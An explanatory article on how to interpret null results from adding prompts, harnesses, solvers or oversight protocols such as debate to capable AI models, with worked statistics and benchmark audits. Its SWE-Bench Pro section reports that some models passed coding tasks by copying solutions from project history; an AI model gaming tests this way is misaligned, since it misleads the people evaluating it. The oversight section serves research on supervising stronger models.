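# Ceiling Effects When Structure Is Added to Capable AI Models: How to Read a Null Result

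## What a ceiling effect is and why a null result is ambiguous

A ceiling effect occurs when a cause stops producing a visible increase in its effect because something has reached an upper limit. Researchers encounter it when they try to improve an AI language model by organising its reasoning. Suppose a team writes a reasoning template, a prompt that tells a model to list the premises of a question, work through them and check the result. With the template, a weak model's score on a 400-question test rises from 60% to 70%. A strong model's score rises from 96% to 96.5%, which is two more questions, and the team reports this gain as "not significant". Strong models may have no use for the template, but at least five other explanations fit the same numbers, and under most of them the template could still be useful.

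The template is an example of added structure, which is anything people impose on how a model, or a judge of a model, reasons. The simplest kind is a step-by-step prompt, such as "Let's think step by step," which Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) used in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. Another kind is a required output format, such as JSON, a notation that other programs can read. Formats can help or hurt, and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the same technique can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones. A larger structure is a debate, in which AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge.

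The pattern in the invented example also appears in real experiments. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote harnesses, which are programs that surround another model with prompts, routing rules and checks. Four benchmarks (standard question sets) measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. On average, the harnesses raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 48.8% to 75.0%, and that of the stronger one, Gemini-3.5-flash, from 76.1% to 87.1%. On one benchmark, Gemini-3.5-flash already scored 98% without a harness, and its average score with one fell to 96%.

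### What "not significant" means

The 400 questions are a sample of all the questions of that kind the team might have asked, and another 400 would give slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For the strong model's gain, it is about 1.3 points if we treat the runs with and without the template as separate samples.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of an estimate. If the team repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The strong model's interval runs from −2.1 to 3.1 points, and the weak model's from 3.4 to 16.6. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if, when the true difference is zero, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. In practice, this means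 the 95% interval excludes zero. Only the weak model's interval does, so the strong model's comparison is a null result, meaning the team found no significant difference.

That interval is compatible with a true gain of three points from the template, but also with a true loss of two. The strong model got 16 questions wrong without the template, so a three-point gain would mean that the template fixes 12 of those errors.

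Power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. The template reduced the weak model's errors by a quarter, from 160 to 120. If it also reduced the strong model's errors by a quarter, the true gain would be one point, and this experiment's power to detect it would be roughly one in eight.

A null result can mean that any effect is negligible or that the data can't rule out a larger one, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) contains both cases. Ku gave eight models questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, under three prompts, one of which prescribed a structured method of eliminating answers. On 1,037 questions, no model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. Ku then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, here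 two points. The test showed equivalence in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but in none for the two smallest models, so for them a real effect of more than two points remained possible. Small samples can also show an effect that a larger sample does not. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored anywhere from 53.2% to 70.1% depending on the prompt, a significant difference, but its three scores on the larger set were within 1.5 points of one another.

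### Two older meanings of the term

In statistics, a ceiling effect occurs when a measuring instrument cannot record values above some limit. If half of a class scores 100% on an exam, the exam cannot rank those students, and a teaching method that improved them further would not raise their marks. For AI models, the measurement ceiling is the limit of a test above which real improvement cannot show in the score. Some tasks have such a limit by nature, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls task saturation. Its example is two superintelligent tic-tac-toe players, who always tie.

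In pharmacology, a ceiling effect is instead a property of the drug, meaning that raising the dose beyond some point adds no further effect. *Buprenorphine induces ceiling in respiratory depression but not in analgesia* (2006) describes an experiment in which ten healthy volunteers received a low dose of an opioid painkiller and ten others received twice as much. Opioids slow breathing, and at the point of strongest effect the low-dose group breathed 13.1 litres a minute and the high-dose group 12.0, a difference that was not significant. The equipment could have recorded a lower figure. The corresponding idea for AI models is the intervention ceiling, where the added structure cannot improve this model's performance any further, whatever the test.

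The experiment also measured pain relief. The larger dose raised the electric current that volunteers could tolerate by up to 160%, compared with 29% for the smaller dose. So a drug can have a ceiling for one effect and not for another. Similarly, a template that adds nothing to a model's accuracy may still make its errors easier to spot. The evidence for the breathing ceiling is weak, though, because the researchers inferred it from a non-significant difference between two groups of ten. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives an interval for that difference of about −0.4 to 2.6 litres a minute, so the doubled dose may well have depressed breathing further.

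### Six explanations of a null result

A measurement ceiling is the easiest to suspect because it often shows in the baseline, the score without the added structure. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the LSAT questions with a minimal prompt, which left 1.2 points of headroom (the distance from the baseline to the highest possible score). Ku's equivalence margin was two points. The test could have shown that a prompt lowered GPT-5's score, but no prompt could have raised the score by more than the margin.

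The highest attainable score may also be below 100%, because answer keys and graders contain errors. If the key is wrong on 12 of the 400 questions, someone who answers everything correctly scores 97%. This is the label ceiling, and a model that scores 96% is one point below it. Such errors are common. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for tests with reliably checkable answers for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they found that most of the available benchmarks were either saturated, meaning that models already scored near the top, or noisily labelled.

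An intervention ceiling can be far below the top of the scale. *Less Is More* (2026) reports results for more than 45 variants of a prompt for one model, gpt-oss-120b, on hard formal reasoning problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 71–79%. Scores could still have risen by more than 20 points, so the limit seems to be what a single prompt can do for this model. That limit may not apply to other kinds of structure, and the paper proposes combining two specialised prompts as a next step.

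Adding structure often helps little because the model already does the work without being told to. Ariel and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, and asked it for only the final answers to 398 competition mathematics questions. It still wrote long answers to 79% of them. Step-by-step prompting added 2.7 points over that baseline. It added 16.0 points over a stricter baseline, in which the researchers began the model's reply for it and cut it off after a few words. Written reasoning therefore helped this model a lot, even though asking for it made little difference.

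An average can show no effect because gains and losses cancel. On 3,900 questions, the best harness that Qian and colleagues tested on Gemini-3.5-flash corrected 772 wrong answers and turned 63 right answers wrong. Had the two counts been equal, the average would have shown no effect despite hundreds of changed answers. Effects can also cancel between models. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), making a model commit to explicit premises helped GPT-4.1-mini, a standard model, and interfered with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Averaging the two would hide both effects. That experiment used only eight questions, so it illustrates the possibility but is weak evidence for the size of the effects.

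Sometimes a null result occurs because the people or models given a structure did not follow it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave pairs of employees at the retailer Gap a protocol for drafting a document together with an AI assistant. Of the 165 participants whose behaviour they classified, 37 followed the protocol as intended, 77 could not meet their partners online, and 51 met but did not use the assistant jointly. An average over all 165 therefore measures the effect of handing out the protocol, whether or not people followed it.

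A null result may also mean that the structure is poor for any model. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, harnesses written by Grok-0.1 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 7.5 points and Gemini-3.5-flash's by 1.9. Harnesses written by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning effort raised the same models' scores by 35.2 and 16.2 points. A team that had tried only Grok's harnesses could easily have concluded that added structure couldn't help Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger model.

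The last explanation is that the experiment had too little statistical power. In that case, there is a real gain and the test could measure it, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can test these explanations by using harder questions that need the same skills, adding more questions of the same difficulty, or correcting the errors in the answer key. The expected results of these changes differ depending on which explanation is right.

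| Explanation | Harder questions | More questions | Corrected answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement ceiling | A gain appears | The gain stays small, though it may become significant | Little change |
| Label ceiling | A gain appears only if the new key is sound | The gain stays small, though it may become significant | Scores rise with and without the structure; hidden gains on misgraded questions appear |
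| Intervention ceiling | Still no gain, despite the room | The interval narrows around zero | Little change |
| Gains cancelled by losses | The balance shifts, usually towards a gain | The average stays near zero while corrected and spoiled answers both pile up | Little change |
| Structure not followed, or useless to every model | Still no gain | The interval narrows around zero | Little change |
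| Too little power | Unclear: the possible gain grows, and so does the noise | A real gain becomes significant | Slightly less noise |

A gain on harder questions is consistent with cancellation as well as a measurement ceiling, because a harder test has more wrong answers for the structure to correct and fewer right ones for it to spoil. To tell the two apart, the team can count how many answers on the original test changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. An intervention ceiling and a useless structure give the same predictions throughout the table, but testing a weak model helps distinguish them. In the opening example, the weak model's ten-point gain makes it unlikely that the template helps no model. The team has to read the strong model's output to find out whether it followed the template.

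Correcting the key may also fail to reveal a larger gain. Suppose 12 of the strong model's 16 apparent errors were right answers that the key marked wrong. With a corrected key, the model scores 99% without the template, so it had one point of room to improve instead of four. The template's gain is still half a point. Correcting the key reveals a larger gain only if the template had been fixing answers on the misgraded questions.

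A null result can have several explanations at once, and for strong models they tend to occur together. GPT-5 had almost no room to improve on the LSAT questions, and it also reasons before it answers, whether or not a prompt prescribes a method. Ku found that switching off this thinking phase lowered the accuracy of frontier models by up to eight points, so the test can detect a loss of reasoning even though it can barely detect a gain. A harder exam would leave more room for a gain, but a structured prompt would probably still supply little that the model lacks.

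### Why the ambiguity matters for oversight

The same problem affects scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Its methods, called oversight protocols, add structure meant to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right.

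*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the main protocols. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Other researchers use a looser form in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half of the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it favours. The name comes from *Open consultancy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. The natural baseline is a judge who decides without help.

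Researchers test oversight protocols such as debate on current models, but the protocols are meant to supervise stronger ones. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, on the systems of the time, oversight techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome". A judge who can already check an answer alone gains nothing from a debate about it, so we should expect a null result even from a protocol that will be badly needed later. To avoid this problem, Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which the model outperforms ordinary people but falls short of experts, so that the judge can benefit from the protocol and experts can still verify the outcome.

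A null result can also come from choosing the wrong pair of models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. In the other two, debate had no significant effect, and the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A laboratory that had tested only those two pairings would have had a reason to drop debate.

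Few other sources of evidence could correct such a mistake. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using these protocols in production, so a decision to adopt or abandon one rests largely on experiments. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A researcher who attributes every null result to a ceiling can defend a useless protocol indefinitely by claiming it will start to help with the next, stronger model.

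## Measuring how much room is left for improvement

A researcher who attributes a null result to a ceiling should be able to say how many answers could still have improved. That number depends on the baseline accuracy, a, and on how the added structure changes individual answers. The rescue rate, r, is the share of wrong baseline answers that the structure corrects, and the harm rate, h, is the share of correct baseline answers that it makes wrong.

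### Deriving the gain

On a test of N questions, a model without the structure gets aN right and (1 − a)N wrong. The structure then adds (1 − a)N × r right answers and removes aN × h of them. Dividing the difference by N gives the change in accuracy:

gain = (1 − a)r − ah

This follows from counting alone, so it holds exactly for any before-and-after comparison on the same questions. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) use it to study what happens when a model gets a second attempt at an answer.

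Suppose a structure fixes 30% of a model's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers. A model with 60% baseline accuracy gains 0.4 × 30 = 12 points and loses 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, for a net gain of 11.4 points. A model at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 0.95, for a net gain of 0.55. The second net gain is about a twentieth of the first, even though the structure fixes the same share of errors in both cases.

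Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even ratio:

r/h = a/(1 − a)

To break even, a structure's rescue rate must be 1.5 times its harm rate at a baseline of 60%, and 19 times at 95%. Because the rescue rate can't exceed 100%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a loss at 95%, as Reitich points out. A structure with rescue rate r and harm rate h stops helping at a baseline of r/(r + h). For a rescue rate of 30% and a harm rate of 1%, that baseline is 96.8%. On a model scoring 98%, the same structure would lower the score by about 0.4 points.

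Zhang asked 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to reconsider their answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B did this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each model fixed 35% of its errors. The small model started at 17% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The large model started at 89%, where the break-even ratio is 8.4, and lost 1.1 points even though it spoiled only 5.4%.

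The example with fixed rates probably overstates how much strong models can improve, because their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6–1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, but easy errors plausibly disappear first as models improve.

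The two rates are not fixed properties of a model either. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, to each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 errors and spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, so even fixing all 81 errors would not have offset the 114 spoiled answers. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 errors and spoiled 10 of 173 right answers. A team therefore has to measure both rates for the structure, model and questions it cares about.

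### Why harm is easier to see than benefit

At a baseline of 95%, a score can rise by at most five points but can fall by 95. A one-point increase in the harm rate lowers accuracy by 0.95 points, while a one-point increase in the rescue rate raises it by 0.05 points.

The same asymmetry limits what we can infer from published totals. In the opening example, the template raised the strong model's score from 384 to 386 right answers out of 400. It may have fixed two errors and spoiled no right answers, or fixed all 16 errors and spoiled 14 right answers. The harm rate in this sample was therefore at most 3.6%, but the rescue rate could be anything from 12.5% to 100%. A null result near the top of a test is thus decent evidence that a structure does little damage, but almost no evidence of how well it fixes errors.

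Reitich applies this reasoning to an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K questions and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its original errors, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The exact numbers can't be worked out from the published totals.

To tell whether a null result reflects a lack of room for improvement, researchers need to record whether each answer was right before and after the procedure. In Zhang's results on 1,319 GSM8K questions, Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 errors but spoiled 31 right answers, going from 1,220 right answers to 1,216. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after. None of its answers moved between right and wrong, because the procedure let the model keep or change each answer and it always kept them.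 It had 786 wrong answers to fix, so lack of room cannot explain its null result.

### Finding the label ceiling

The formula so far assumes that a perfect answerer would score 100%. If the label ceiling is L, the structure can raise the score only by fixing errors on questions that the test marks properly, so the formula becomes:

gain = (L − a)r − ah

The break-even ratio becomes a/(L − a). If the answer key is wrong on 12 of the 400 questions, as before, then L is 97%. For the strong model at 96%, the ratio rises from 24 to 96.

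Checking every question by hand is laborious, so it makes sense to start with the questions that strong models miss. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so bad questions are concentrated among the apparent errors of strong models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this with samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one of them missed. Bad questions and wrong keys caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, and 48% on GSM8K. They caused only 5% on the high-school mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad exam for AI models. A team therefore can't assume that the last few errors on a familiar test come from flaws in the test.

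Two other studies suggest ways to find mislabelled items with less work. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42–48% of the errors made by the five most accurate image-recognition models it analysed were on images that people or AI judges had flagged as mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate statistically how difficult each question is and how able each model is. Of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled.

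In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. For four of them, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. Across all six, they attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading program and 19 to the model. On one problem about the tension in a rope, the grader gave the model no credit for answering P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

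A model can be close to a test's ceiling even when its score is in the middle of the scale. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written by experts. In a separate set of runs, it failed 98 of the questions at every attempt. Physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. If a perfect answerer would also be marked wrong on the 90 questions where the model wasn't at fault, the label ceiling is 112 out of 202, or about 55%. The headroom is then eight points rather than 53, and the break-even ratio is 5.8 rather than 0.9. A test without such flaws has a ratio of 5.8 at a baseline of 85%.

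After the physicists removed the 86 defective questions, the model scored 78.7% on the remaining 116. As Ansari and colleagues note, the two scores come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them is not purely a correction for the defects. But a useful structure could still raise the score on the cleaned test by up to about 21 points.

An audit of missed questions can put the ceiling too high or too low. Vendrow and colleagues warn that it overlooks bad questions on which every model agrees with the key, which makes the estimate too high. Counting every flawed question as a lost mark makes the estimate too low. They found 27 bad or mislabelled questions in their sample of 300 from GSM8K, which would suggest a ceiling of 91%. Yet the average model made only about ten errors on the sample, a score of nearly 97%, because models often guess correctly what the writer of a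 muddled question meant.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that asks models to add features to real software projects and runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI had recommended it in February as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a review of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Those flawed tasks make up at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so if the flaws cause correct solutions to fail, the ceiling was no higher than about 84%.

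The newer benchmark turned out to be worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

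The best model scored 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. That is above the ceiling of about 70% that would apply if a correct solution failed every broken task. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. OpenAI found tests that were too strict, instructions that were misleading or omitted requirements, and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers judged this last fault to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Removing those tasks from the count of broken ones raises the ceiling to roughly 75–77%, which is still below the best score.

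Models can also pass a flawed task without solving it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. Memorised answers could have a similar effect. The study of item response theory found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for its peers, which suggests that those keys were in its training data.

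Therefore, 70% is a rough ceiling for an honest solver working only from the instructions, and a model that scores 70% on SWE-Bench Pro may have little left to gain from better reasoning. A score of 80% is consistent with this ceiling because some of those passes are undeserved. Undeserved passes also reduce the measurable room for improvement, because a structure that turns an incomplete solution into a complete one doesn't raise the score if the incomplete one had already passed. An audit of only the failed tasks cannot find these passes. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, the hidden tests accepted only a wrong solution, because the benchmark had copied them from a version of the project that still contained the bug.

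### What benchmark saturation measures

Researchers often call a benchmark saturated to mean that it has no room left for improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more exactly and applies the definition to 60 text benchmarks. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores apart again.

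Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high.

That count depends on a convention for calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 96% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, their method treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points and a high index of 0.75. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a very low index of 0.003. When they tried using the full number of questions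 on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has any room left for improvement.

A more serious limitation for interpreting a null result is that Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models that all scored 30% would produce an index of 1. The index shows whether a benchmark separates the best models, but not whether a template or a debate could raise their scores, which depends on the label ceiling.

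Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as a test grows. Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to saturate more slowly than others of similar age.

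Several popular safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as those with fixed options, and writing questions without a template did not help. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mainly because they were newer. Private test questions also appeared to offer no protection, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks, so this null result comes from a comparison with little statistical power.

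### A logic solver that added less than a point

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested a structure that should help with logic, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate program, the solver, works out the answer. The baseline was the same model reasoning step by step in ordinary language. On three public benchmarks, the solver changed the average accuracy of four strong models by between −0.25 and +0.63 points.

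On PrOntoQA, all four models scored 100% with and without the solver, a measurement ceiling that left no room for improvement. On LogicalDeduction, the baselines were between 99.67% and 100%, so the solver had almost no errors to fix. It lowered every model's score by up to one percentage point.

On ProofWriter, the four models scored between 96.4% and 98.6% without the solver. When they translated the problems for the solver, all four scored 98.6% or 98.7%. This shared limit could be a label ceiling, with the answer key wrong on about eight of the 600 problems, or an intervention ceiling in the solver method. GPT-5 averaged 99.57% without the solver when its prompt included a few worked examples. Unless it was reproducing mistakes in the key, higher scores are possible and the limit is an intervention ceiling.

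These benchmarks could still show harm. On ProofWriter, GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, could have gained at most 1.2 points, but the solver cut its accuracy by 53.8 points, from 98.8% to 45.0%. Small models often write invalid logic, and the system then picks an answer at random.

Wang and colleagues also generated new problems that needed up to 17 steps of reasoning, whereas the public benchmarks with a stated depth go no higher than five. The last column of the table shows the solver's gain divided by the share of problems the baseline got wrong.

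| Reasoning steps | Without solver | With solver | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of baseline errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 | 14% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 | 7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 | 25% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 | 25% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 | 35% |

The gain on long problems shows that the null result on the public benchmarks does not extend to harder logic. Lack of headroom only partly explains that null result. On problems of three to five steps, the baseline left ten points of room, and the solver gained less than one point. If lack of room had been the only obstacle, the solver would have removed a similar share of errors at every problem length, but it removed a far larger share on long problems. So the public benchmarks both leave little room for a gain and use problems that are too short for a solver to help much.

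The size of the gain on long problems is less certain. Wang and colleagues built these problems from logical formulas, which may favor the solver, and they discarded any problem on which the solver and a language model disagreed. They describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound.

### Counting the answers that could still change

The calculation for any null result begins with the label ceiling. The team should check every question the model missed with or without the structure, without knowing which condition each answer came from. Checking only the baseline's errors would correct answers wrongly marked as mistakes in the baseline condition but not in the structured one. A random sample of the answers marked right is also worth checking, since some may be wrong.

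In the opening example, the 12 wrong keys put the label ceiling at 388 right answers, and the strong model's baseline was 384. If all 12 of those questions are among the model's apparent errors and the test has no other flaws, the headroom is four questions, or one percentage point.

The template can fix only those four answers, but it can spoil any of the 384 right ones. With a rescue rate of 30% and a harm rate of 1%, it should fix about one answer and spoil about four, lowering the score by 0.7 points. The weak model started with 240 right answers and about 148 real errors, so the same rates predict a gain of 10.5 points. The team observed gains of half a point for the strong model and ten points for the weak one. The strong model's confidence interval ran from −2.1 to 3.1 points, which includes the predicted loss, so both results are compatible with a template that is equally good at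 fixing either model's errors.

The last step is to compare the headroom with the smallest gain that would matter in practice. If the team cares about gains of two points or more, a test with one point of headroom cannot show such a gain, even with more questions of the same kind. The test needs harder questions or a finer scoring rule. If the headroom is large enough, the next thing to check is the sample size.

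## Checking whether the experiment could have detected a gain

In the opening example, the standard error of 1.3 points for the strong model's gain was calculated as if the runs with and without the template were separate samples. But the model answered the same 400 questions both times. This paired design lets the team compare the runs question by question instead of comparing two totals.

### Counting the answers that change

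Suppose the template fixes b wrong answers and spoils c right ones on a test of N questions. The gain is (b − c)/N, and questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times contribute nothing to it. The standard error of the gain also depends on the changed answers:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The standard error of the strong model's two-answer gain is 0.35 points if the template corrected two errors and introduced none. If it corrected all 16 errors but made 14 right answers wrong, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is no smaller than it would be without pairing.

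A small difference in scores can hide many changed answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version that needs less memory. The typical share of questions whose outcome changed was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

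McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the changed answers. If the structure makes no difference on average, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a spoiled answer, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus reconsidered its answers in Zhang's experiment, it fixed 27 and spoiled 31, which gives z = −0.53, far from significant.

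This large-sample version becomes unreliable when few answers change. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it misses too many real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. They enumerated every possible outcome in 9,595 scenarios, and the mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. In one of their examples, 16 of 161 cancer patients moved into complete response after further treatment and 6 moved out of it. The exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level.

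Excluding questions with wrong keys, the strong model made only four errors that the template could fix. If the template fixed all four and introduced no new errors, the mid-p value would be 0.0625, so even a perfect template would produce a null result. The large-sample version of the test would give 0.046, but it is unreliable with only four changed answers.

### How many questions a test needs

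Before running an experiment, a team can estimate how many questions it needs from the share of answers it expects to change, d, and the expected gain, g. With baseline accuracy a, rescue rate r and harm rate h, these are d = (1 − a)r + ah and g = (1 − a)r − ah. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

The manual for the statistics program Stata gives the general form of this formula under the command *power pairedproportions*. When the gain is small, it is close to 7.85 × d/g². *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several alternative formulas that assume different variances, so the results are planning figures rather than exact requirements.

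The table applies it to a structure that fixes 30% of errors and makes 1% of right answers wrong. The last column assumes that no right answers become wrong.

| Baseline | Fixed per 1,000 questions | Spoiled per 1,000 questions | Gain (points) | Questions needed | Questions needed without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 6 | 11.4 | 74 | 63 |
| 80% | 60 | 8 | 5.2 | 195 | 130 |
| 90% | 30 | 9 | 2.1 | 690 | 260 |
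| 95% | 15 | 9.5 | 0.55 | 6,350 | 520 |

Detecting the gain from the same structure takes about 86 times as many questions at 95% as at 60%. The gain is about 21 times smaller, which alone would multiply the number of questions by about 430, but fewer answers change, so there is less noise. Without pairing, the team would need about 270 questions in each condition at 60% and about 23,000 at 95%.

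Most of the increase in the required sample size comes from harm. A 1% harm rate barely affects the requirement when baseline accuracy is 60%, but raises it twelvefold at 95%, because the spoiled answers cancel nearly two-thirds of the fixed ones. A pilot study that measures the harm rate is therefore especially useful for strong models.

So a ceiling can itself cause low power, because a high baseline shrinks the gain in the raw score, and a small gain is hard to detect. In practice, it matters whether more questions of the same kind would solve the problem. At a baseline of 95%, 6,350 questions would be enough, and at 96%, about 29,400 would. At 96.8%, the added structure fixes as many answers as it spoils, so there is no average gain to detect, however many questions are used.

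### Reading the interval

After the experiment, the confidence interval shows which gains remain plausible. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, and adding a structure corrects three wrong answers but makes two right answers wrong. The gain is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.12. The 90% interval (1.645 standard errors on either side) runs from about −1.3 to +2.3 points.

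This result excludes a three-point gain but not a gain of 2.3 points. The model made only ten errors, equal to five percentage points of accuracy, so a 2.3-point gain would remove nearly half of them. An interval that looks narrow on the accuracy scale can therefore include a large reduction in errors.

The interval is approximate because only five answers changed. A score interval, which is more accurate for small counts, runs from about −1.7 to +2.8 points. It still narrowly excludes a three-point gain, but it includes gains that would remove more than half of the errors.

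The null result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is more informative. The model's score fell by 0.3 points on 1,319 questions, with a 90% interval from about −1.3 to +0.6. The upper end of the interval is a net gain of about nine answers, so reconsideration could have reduced the model's 99 baseline errors by at most about 9%. A team that would adopt the method only for a larger reduction can reject it for this model and test.

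### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test turns this reading into a formal rule. An ordinary test looks for evidence against the assumption of no effect, whereas an equivalence test looks for evidence against the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure for psychologists. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gain at least as large as the margin and one against a loss at least that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the effect is taken to be smaller than the margin in either direction. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) describes the equivalent check, which is whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

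The 200-question result passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before they see the data, based on which effects they judge to matter.

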